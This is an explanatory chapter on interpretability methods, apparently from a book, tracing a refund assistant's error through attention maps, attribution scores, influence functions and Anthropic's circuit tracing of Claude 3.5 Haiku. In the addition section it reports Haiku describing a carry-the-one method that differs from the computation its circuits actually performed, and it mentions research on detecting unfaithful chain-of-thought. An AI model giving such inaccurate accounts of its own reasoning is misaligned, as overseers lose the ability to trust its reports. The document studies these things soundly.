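There is little to search in the refund log. The lookup returned the right date and the second call to the model produced the promise, so the second call is the faulty step. The engineers now have a location, as they did when they forced the serving program to print its stack.

Suppose the engineers also have everything needed for an exact replay. The shop runs an open-weight model on its own machines, uses the repeatable kernels, and has recorded all the content, the seed and the software version. The engineers replay the customer's message 1,000 times and get the same promise every time, with every activation the same to the last digit.

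Exact replay lets the engineers be confident that the record is complete and inspect any number in the computation. But 1,000 identical runs contain no more information than one, so the engineers can't learn from them whether the customer's tone or the wording of the rule mattered. To find out, they have to change something, and the new run is then no longer a replay of what happened.

With the new kernels, Qwen3 gave the same birthplace for Feynman every time, but that did not explain why its scores for "Queens" and "New York City" were so close that a rounding error could change the answer.

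## Attention maps and attribution scores under test

The shop's engineers could also use tools that researchers have built to show which parts of a prompt mattered. A typical tool shades the words by importance, so the engineers might see "never left its bag" in dark red and conclude that this remark got the customer the refund. Such shading can look sensible and still be wrong about which words influenced the model. When researchers checked it by changing the inputs, it sometimes did no better than chance.

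### What an attention map leaves out

The easiest shading to produce uses numbers the model computes anyway. A language model contains hundreds or thousands of attention heads, units that each bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. For each earlier token j, a head computes a weight:

αⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

The query q is a list of d numbers computed from the current position, and the key kⱼ is a list of the same length computed from token j. Their product is large when they match well. The rest of the formula works like the one that turns token scores into probabilities, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. An attention map shows these weights, usually as colour over the text.

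The head then uses the weights to build its output:

output = Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the activations at token j, and f is a learned transformation that turns them into another list of numbers, the projected value vector. An attention map shows the attention weights α but leaves out f. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) argue that this makes the map misleading, because a token with a large weight adds almost nothing if its vector is short. They measure a token's contribution by multiplying its weight by the length of its vector.

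Suppose one head in the refund assistant gives a weight of 0.9 to "30" in the shop's rule and 0.1 to "bag" in the customer's message:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of projected value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| bag | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The attention map would be dark over the rule and pale over the remark, although the remark contributes more than five times as much to the output.

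Kobayashi and colleagues found that attention heads in BERT, a language model from 2018, put a lot of weight on punctuation and on a marker that separates passages, but the vectors there were short, so their contributions were generally small. The separator's small contribution helps explain an earlier finding that changing the weights on it hardly affected BERT's predictions. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones.

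In newer models, much of the attention weight goes to the first token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, a large open-weight model, almost 80% of the attention falls on the marker that opens the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's weights must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when no token has useful information for the head, and the opening marker is a harmless place. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* that the vectors at the sink were 3 to 10 times shorter than typical ones in five open-weight models.

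Barbero and colleagues describe one attention head in Google's Gemma 7B that does little unless the previous token is an apostrophe. When it is, the head attends sharply to the apostrophe, whose vector is long. Otherwise, it attends to the opening marker. An engineer who knows about attention sinks can read this head almost like an if-else statement, but others might conclude that the opening marker is the most important word in the prompt.

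### Mixing across layers

The first layer mixes information from earlier tokens, possibly including the refund rule, into the numbers stored at "bag". A later head that attends to the position of "bag" may therefore be retrieving the rule.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced a way to account for this, called attention rollout. It treats each layer's output at a position as half what was there before and half what attention brought in, then multiplies the weights along every path from an input token to the final position and adds up the paths. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes out the calculation for two layers. With invented numbers for the refund, it might go like this:

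- In layer 1, the position of "bag" gives 0.8 of its attention to "30" and 0.2 to itself. After the halving, it holds 0.4 of "30" and 0.6 of "bag".
- In layer 2, the current position, "are", gives 0.9 of its attention to the position of "bag" and 0.1 to itself. After the halving, it takes 0.45 from that position.
- The share from "30" is 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, and the share from "bag" is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27.

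The layer-2 map shows no attention to "30", yet rollout gives it two-thirds as much influence as "bag". Rollout still ignores the lengths of the vectors, but *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) describes later methods that include them. Even these methods measure only how much information arrives at a position, and later layers may not use it.

### The dispute over attention

In 2019 researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word, with a single attention step at the end. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, changing the attention should change the prediction.

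One of Jain and Wallace's networks rated a film review as negative and gave most of its attention to the word "waste". They kept everything else fixed and searched for other attention weights that would give the same result. They found a set that put most of the attention on "was", and the network's output was still 0.01, strongly negative. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically moved the output by only 0.006. Across ten kinds of dataset, they could often change the attention drastically while barely changing the prediction. An exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words were strong signs of a positive case and moving attention away from them changed the result.

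Jain and Wallace also compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output was to small changes in the word, and how much the output changed when they deleted it. On film reviews, the rankings by attention and by sensitivity had a correlation of about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For a simpler network that did not mix information between words before the attention step, the correlation was about 0.65.

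Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the evidence on correlations but objected to the swapped weights. A trained part of the network computes its attention weights, and Jain and Wallace had cut that part off and picked new weights separately for every text. Nobody had shown that any trained network would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that an explanation is not false just because another one exists.

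In their own tests, they first forced a network to attend equally to every word. Its accuracy at sorting news stories hardly fell, so those stories could not help settle the question. On diabetes notes, its F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then trained entire networks to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. One such network scored 0.906 on film reviews, against 0.902 for the original. But the different attention weights were less useful in a simple network that saw each word in isolation. That network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently.

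So the original weights did contain information about which words mattered for the task. But Wiegreffe and Pinter too had found networks with different attention and similar answers, and they warned researchers against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a prediction. This is an early case of the problem that several circuits can account for one output.

Recent work has extended these tests to models that generate text. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation, in every head at once. This raised average attention to those tokens by 16% to 24%, but predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Predictions seemed to get slightly worse in a Llama model with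 three billion parameters, and the effects in a fourth model cancelled out.

Adding commas at the boundaries between clauses did improve predictions, so the tokens themselves mattered. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through the information stored at their positions, and that the amount of attention they receive is a poor indicator of that contribution. They confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five places apart, while the null results concern longer distances. The Llama tests used only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya also changed all the heads together, so an individual head may still be readable, like the one for apostrophes.

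### Scores for each part of the input

Attribution scores are meant to measure how much each part of the input affected the output, which attention weights don't measure. Gradient scores are the simplest kind. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes when those numbers change very slightly. Gradient scores can mislead if the output has levelled off. Once a prompt has made a refund nearly certain, small changes to the numbers for any word make almost no difference, so every word may score close to zero.

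Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline b, an input that stands for "nothing here", and moving in a straight line to the real input x. The score of feature j is

scoreⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × the average gradient for feature j along the line

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. It uses the fitted weights as the attribution scores.

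Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To score a piece of text, engineers add the pieces to the prompt one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the output changes when that piece arrives. In the refund example, the chance of a refund was 24% with the customer's remark about the bag and 5% without it. Suppose the engineers also run the prompt without the 30-day rule:

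| Prompt contains | Chance of a refund |
|---|---|
| neither the rule nor the remark | 60% |
| the remark only | 90% |
| the rule only | 5% |
| both | 24% |

Adding the remark first raises the chance from 60% to 90%, or 30 points. Adding it after the rule raises the chance from 5% to 24%, or 19 points. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, +24.5 points. The rule lowers the chance by 55 points if it is added first and by 66 if it is added second, so its value is −60.5. The two values add up to −36 points, the change from 60% to 24%.

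People like Shapley values partly because of that neat total. But the remark's score of +24.5 overstates its effect in the actual conversation, where deleting it lowers the chance by 19 points. Half of the score comes from prompts without the refund rule, which the shop never sends.

The amount of computation also grows quickly with the length of the text. Two sentences make four combinations, but 20 make more than a million. SHAP, a widely used set of methods, therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations or by other shortcuts. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even SHAP can require a lot of computation on long texts.

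### Maps that barely changed

If a map explains a model, destroying what the model has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image-recognition networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Their maps highlighted the pixels that supposedly mattered, such as the outline of a bird. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map after each layer.

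The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change, no matter how much of the network was randomised. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, so those methods passed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird remained visible in its maps after several rounds of randomising, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, were soon unrelated to the original ones.

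In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, which looked like the explanation for a correct answer. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using any trained model. When the picture shows a bird, the edge detector's output looks much like a convincing explanation, because it outlines the part people expect to matter.

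A failed check is easier to interpret than a passed one, but even whether a method fails depends on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomising test with pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. When a picture contains a single object, a map that highlights it looks right whatever the network has learned.

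The shop's engineers could run a similar check by scrambling the assistant's weights and running the tool again. If the tool still shades "never left its bag", the shading reflects the text and can't explain what the trained model did with it.

### Agreement between methods

An engineer who doesn't trust one method might compare several, but in 2022 Krishna and colleagues found that common methods frequently give conflicting scores for the same prediction. They called this "the disagreement problem" and found that data scientists tend to choose between the methods by personal rules of thumb.

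Attribution methods can agree with one another and still be wrong. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this inside GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that people may be able to name. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a related gradient method ranked 116 such features by their importance for judging whether a film review was positive. Xie and Al-Moubayed then raised each feature in turn and measured how far the model's preference moved between "wonderful" and "awful".

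The three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the measured size of the effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The scores had no reliable relation to the direction of the effects, so they didn't help predict whether raising a feature would push the model towards "wonderful" or "awful".

The setup may explain part of the mismatch, because the methods scored a small separate classifier trained on GPT-2's features, while the study measured effects in GPT-2 itself. The study also used an old model with 124 million parameters. Still, the result fits how the methods work, since they share much of their mathematics and can therefore make the same mistakes.

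Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change their sentiment in a known way. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, the scores identified the changed features fairly well, at 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they removed the one word that carried the sentiment, the result was 0.52. This is a problem for investigators because a bad answer can come from a missing instruction as well as from an unfortunate sentence.

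### When scores can't beat guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these failures follow from how some common methods work. Suppose the two rows of the refund table with the rule stay the same, but without the rule, the remark lowers the chance of a refund from 60% to 41%. The remark's Shapley value is now the average of −19 and +19, which is zero. In the shop's real prompt, which includes the rule, the remark still raises the chance by 19 points. Because the score also counts how the model would respond to prompts it never receives, it would lead the engineers to ignore a sentence that nearly quintupled the chance of a refund.

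The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature changes near a given input, for instance whether it rises or falls. It applies under these conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output on a baseline. It is also linear, meaning that if the model merely adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.
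- The feature can vary over a range around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to contain ones that behave in the specified way near the input and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.
- The person judges from the score alone, without further knowledge of the model or how its developers trained it.

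Bilodeau and colleagues then show that, for any rule the person might use to read the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

When the question is whether the feature has any effect, specificity is the rate at which the person correctly says "no effect", and sensitivity is the rate at which they correctly say "effect". Each rate is taken for the model that makes it lowest. Someone who flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches the limit. The proof works the same way as the altered table. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model combines the two, so two models with opposite behaviour can have identical scores.

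The theorem covers the worst case, so attribution methods could do better on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

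None of these networks was a language model. The theorem as stated also assumes features that vary continuously, such as the numbers that represent a token. It does not cover a sentence that is either present or absent, although the refund table shows that Shapley values can mislead in that case too.

Repetition in prompts is a further difficulty. A customer may write that a jacket is "unworn" and also that it "never left its bag", and two equally accurate models could rely on different phrases. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking of features can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally accurate models, and place every feature above or below every other.

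Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question exactly and then running the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether any of ten pixels affects a model's output, with no false alarms and a more than 90% chance of detecting a real effect, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. In the refund case, the engineers already test the remark's effect directly by rerunning the model without it, so they don't need an attribution score.

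### Tests on current language models

The scores are harder to test on text because a word can't be removed by a small fraction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives two requirements: scores should predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changed input should be similar to the model's training data. Gradients fail the first requirement because they describe the effects of tiny changes, whereas people delete or rewrite whole words. Methods that delete words fail the second because the remaining text is often unlike anything the model was trained on.

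In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models, the largest with eight billion parameters. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removed the rest and checked how much of the original prediction remained. They then did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of equal size. If the scores identify the tokens that matter to the prediction, the highest-scoring tokens should preserve it better than most of the random sets do.

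In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method on English text, attribution scores did worse than a random choice of words more often than they did better. Most of these failures came from gradient-based scores, which tended to pick function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a", over words like "gorgeous". Benchmarks without a random comparison can miss this, because removing almost any words makes a prediction worse.

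The result also depended on what Basu and Chakraborty did with the other tokens. In one version they deleted them, and in another they replaced them with tokens from other texts. These are the shares of random sets that the tokens chosen by attention beat:

| Model and task | Other tokens deleted | Other tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86% | 43% |
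| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another | 77% | 78% |

In the first row, attention seems a good guide to Llama 3.2 under one test and worse than chance under the other. Basu and Chakraborty suggest relying on a score only when both tests support it, as both do for Qwen. They also found no relation between how well the scores did and how closely the words they picked out matched those people had marked as important. An engineer therefore can't tell whether a map is faithful by checking whether it looks reasonable.

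Attribution methods are improving by some measures. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence from the prompt through the sentences the model has already written. Its graphs connect stretches of text, while other researchers' graphs connect features inside a model. In all 80 comparisons reported in its main results, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, deleting the sentences its method ranked highest lowered the probability of the original answer faster than deleting those picked by the methods it builds on. However, deletion tests are the kind of test that gave misleading results for Llama 3.2. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an "open validation problem", because different tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

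### Tracing an answer to training text

All these scores concern the prompt. The engineers may also want to trace the assistant's readiness to promise refunds back to its training data. Influence functions try to do this by estimating how an output would change if one training example had counted slightly more in training:

influence of example z ≈ − (gradient of the output) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the training error on z)

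Both gradients are taken with respect to the model's weights. H is a table describing how the training error curves as pairs of weights change, and it accounts for how the other weights would adjust. A model with 70 billion weights would need a table with about 5 × 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training had settled and that the change is small. Training the model again without the example would check the result directly, but doing so for every candidate would take far too much computation.

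*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler and faster system from the Allen Institute for AI. It searches trillions of tokens of training text for the longest stretches of a model's output that occur there word for word, then ranks the documents that contain them.

A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without that document. "You are eligible for a full refund" probably occurs on thousands of web pages, and removing any one of them might change nothing. A page that expresses the same idea in other words could also be the real influence, and an exact search will miss it.

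*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this weakness in preliminary tests on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace ranked the true source better than a competing method on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell behind by 30 to 45 percentage points because each renamed variable broke the match into short pieces that many documents share.

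Searches like these also need the complete training data, which most companies don't publish. A shop that rents its model usually can't run one.

### Models that need no explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks much of this effort is misdirected. *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that people should base important decisions on models they can follow directly. An explanation that matched a complicated model perfectly would have to be as complicated as the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the user can't tell which. As Wiegreffe and Pinter summarise Rudin's distinction, an explanation only has to reconstruct a decision plausibly, while an interpretable model lets people see how inputs relate to outputs overall, as the coefficients of a linear regression do.

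The shop could follow this advice for part of its problem. Ordinary code could compare the purchase date with the 30-day limit and pass the result to the language model, which would only word the reply. The model might still misstate the result, but the engineers could check the decision by reading one line of code. The advice is harder to follow for everything else the assistant does, because nobody knows how to write rules for holding a conversation.

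*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* tries to make attribution scores more faithful by building the requirements for this into training. If a model is trained on texts with parts masked out, a text with a masked sentence is no longer unfamiliar input, so the effect of masking is easier to interpret.

People who use approximate scores on existing models can defend them more modestly, as a way to choose which experiments to run. Suppose the refund prompt has 60 sentences. Deleting each in turn and replaying the message 1,000 times per deletion would take 60,000 runs, and testing every pair of sentences would take almost 1.8 million. Computing gradient scores for all 60 takes about as much work as a few runs. If the engineers then test only the five highest-scoring sentences, they need 5,000 runs, and the faithfulness of the scores matters less because the engineers use the replays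 to judge which sentences had an effect.

A shortlist can still leave out the real cause, as it probably would for some of Basu and Chakraborty's 18 failed combinations. To guard against this, the engineers can use that study's comparison and also delete five random sentences. If the refund rate falls as much as it does when they delete the five sentences the tool picked, they should look for another tool.

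## Circuit tracing: the closest thing to a trace inside the model

Attribution scores connect the prompt to the answer but leave out the steps in between. A stack trace is useful because it lists a program's intermediate steps, such as `print_receipt` calling `summary`, which called `average`. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method for drawing something similar for a language model, called an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make the graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

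### How researchers build an attribution graph

In each layer of a language model, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information that the attention heads have moved to each token. Superposition makes the MLP's neurons hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues first train a substitute for them that is easier to interpret.

The substitute consists of features, which here are artificial neurons. Each one reads the activations at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

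training error = (features' combined output − real MLP output)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first term makes the features imitate the model, and the second makes them sparse, meaning only a few respond to any one token. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. Sparse features often match something a person can name, such as "Texas". The largest set for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

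Replacing the MLPs with the features gives an imperfect copy of the model, called a replacement model. The best copy of an 18-layer research model picked the same next token as the original about 50% of the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens. In the other cases, an explanation of the copy's output would explain a token that the original didn't pick.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore patch the copy separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record what the features miss at each layer and token, and add it to the copy as error terms. They also hold the attention weights at their values from that run. The patched copy gives exactly the same output as the original. The patching guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the copy reaches the answer the same way.

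With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a multiplication:

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Suppose the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", while the "capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.2. Each contributes its activation times its weight, so "Texas" contributes 2 and "capital" contributes 0.6. The total input to the "Austin" feature is the sum of all such contributions, and each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph.

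Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program ranks the features by their influence on the answer along all paths and typically discards nine-tenths of them, which lowers the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. The remaining graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers name each feature by looking at texts that activate it, then group features that seem to do the same job. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough.

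At this stage the graph is a hypothesis drawn from a copy of the model. To test it, researchers suppress one group of features in the original model during a run and check whether the other features and the answer change as the arrows predict.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have memorised this fact as a whole, but the graph contained intermediate steps:

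```
Dallas  ---> Texas ----------+
                             +---> say "Austin"
capital ---> say a capital --+
```

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in the real model, "Texas" weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. They then took the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland and substituted them for the Texas features in the Dallas run, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

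This applies Zeller's test for a cause to a step in the middle of the computation. It is strong evidence that Haiku used a representation of the state to find the capital. The graph also had direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a memorised shortcut probably contributed to the answer.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Haiku also answers 36 + 59 correctly. At school, people learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The graph for Haiku's answer shows two main parallel paths. One works with approximate sizes and produces an estimate near 92. The other uses only the last digits, with a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and determines that the sum ends in 5. Combining the estimate with the last digit gives 95.

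When Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98. The approximate size was still right, but the last digit was what you would get by adding 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such readings "with a grain of salt".

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the "95" in the same conversation, they found the same parallel paths as before. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learned to add through a separate process, which produced a different method.

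The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active just before the year 1995. A volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so finding the last two digits means adding 36 to 59. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998.

Arithmetic is unusually easy to study because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see which ones activate a feature. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled several features when relying on ordinary text, such as a feature for adding 6 and 9 that they had taken to mean "the sum ends in 5". A wrong label would be much harder to notice on a feature for a concept like politeness.

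### Attribution graphs and stack traces

| | Stack trace | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| What it lists | calls the program actually made | features of a patched copy, with estimated effects |
| Who named the steps | programmers, when they wrote the code | researchers, after the run |
| Shape | a single chain | many paths in parallel |
| What it leaves out | calls that had already returned | the reasons for the attention weights, errors in the copy, inactive features |
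| What it covers | one crash, with pointers to code that other runs share | one token after one prompt |
| Work needed | none, since the program prints it | a few hours for a short prompt |

The names matter most because, unlike the function `average`, a feature labelled "Texas" was not written by anyone, and its label is a guess at what it responds to. In a joint write-up of replications by five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare this work to biology, because a model's mechanisms, like an organism's, arise without anyone programming them. A biologist can find out what an organ does without a specification, but a graph of the refund would have no step marked as a defect, because nobody specified what each step should do.

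The estimate of a few hours comes from Anthropic's summary and applies to prompts of only tens of words. Each graph also explains only one token. The shop's log recorded a prompt of more than 1,300 tokens and a reply of 58, so its engineers would probably trace only the word "eligible" and hope that the important computation happened there.

Tracing also often fails. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from the successes. The estimate is their own rough judgement of a tool they built, but an engineer who generates a graph after an incident should still expect to learn little from it.

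### What the graph leaves out

The most serious gap comes from holding attention fixed. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The next word is "Sally", and the graph traces it to the earlier "Sally". A model usually attends to that earlier word because it followed "Aunt" the first time, but the graph leaves this reason out because it takes the choice of where to attend as given. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because option B looked correct, but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right year. They call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

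The refund could easily be one of these cases. The prompt contained both the 30-day rule and the remark about the bag, and the engineers want to know why the model drew so much on the remark and so little on the rule. A graph could show that features for "unused item" promoted "eligible", but not why the attention heads had fetched that information.

A graph also shows only active features, unless researchers think to add inactive ones. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names turn them off. When Haiku makes up a fact about someone whose name it half recognises, the important thing may be that the "can't answer" features were off, which the graph would usually omit. The refund may have a similar cause, such as a "too late to return" feature that should have come on but didn't.

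The copy's errors can also hide a computation. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Error terms made up almost everything active on the scrambled words. These terms have no label and no incoming arrows, so the researchers couldn't find where the refusal had started.

Finally, the copy may compute an answer differently from the original. Across many pairs of features, the graph's predicted influence had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the real model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the results were fairly similar one layer later but differed more over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically and can't test it. They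 give the most weight to changes in the model's answer, such as the change to "Sacramento".

### Attempts to extend the method

Anthropic released its tracing software for open-weight models in May 2025, and other groups have since tried to reduce the work tracing takes or broaden what it covers. Arora and colleagues found that a model's own MLP neurons are as sparse as trained features. Researchers can therefore trace circuits without first training a replacement model, which also avoids the replacement's errors. *ADAG* (2026) builds on this by automatically grouping the neurons and describing each group, work that Ameisen and colleagues had to do by hand. But *ADAG* still ignores influence that passes through the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends.

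Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI credit Kamath and colleagues (2025) with progress on this problem. Kamath and colleagues calculate which pairs of features cause a head to attend to a token. But the results are rarely simple, because the model spreads the same job over many heads.

Size is another obstacle. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) kept only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph because larger graphs were hard to fit in memory, and it too held attention fixed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended tracing to a model with about four billion parameters that accepts images, but human experts still had to work out the final circuit from each graph.

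Current models may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens in the reasoning and builds a small graph for each sentence. In *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026) used probes instead of circuits, because a circuit usually describes one behaviour rather than a whole answer. They trained these probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, to estimate at each token how far the model was engaged in seven activities, such as recalling facts, settling on an answer and checking it. In Qwen and Llama models, failed answers had less checking relative to settling than successful ones. An investigator could use these estimates to find roughly when a long answer went wrong, but the seven activities are much broader categories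 than "Texas" or "ends in 5".

### Models built to be readable

Ameisen and colleagues made a readable copy of a model that was hard to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained models to be readable by forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They trained these small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations.

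One task was to end a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 parts and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
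3. The copied signal makes the model choose the matching mark.

This account explains why the head attends where it does, which attribution graphs leave out. It also applies to every example of the task, whereas a graph covers one prompt. The circuit still did the task when Gao and colleagues fixed every other part of the model at its average value, and the model did badly when they removed the circuit.

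Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. When they tested the prediction, the model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

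On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. They picked three circuits because they looked simple, then worked them out by hand, spending roughly a day of a researcher's time on each. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

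To use the approach on existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a four-layer model.

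### The pragmatic turn

In late 2025 the Google DeepMind team that studies models' internals announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer them completely. Its post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reports disappointment with its own and the field's progress towards that goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, whose features resemble those in Anthropic's replacement model. It concluded that sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but that simpler methods usually did better once researchers knew what they wanted to study. It also noted that when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which makes such experiments harder to interpret.

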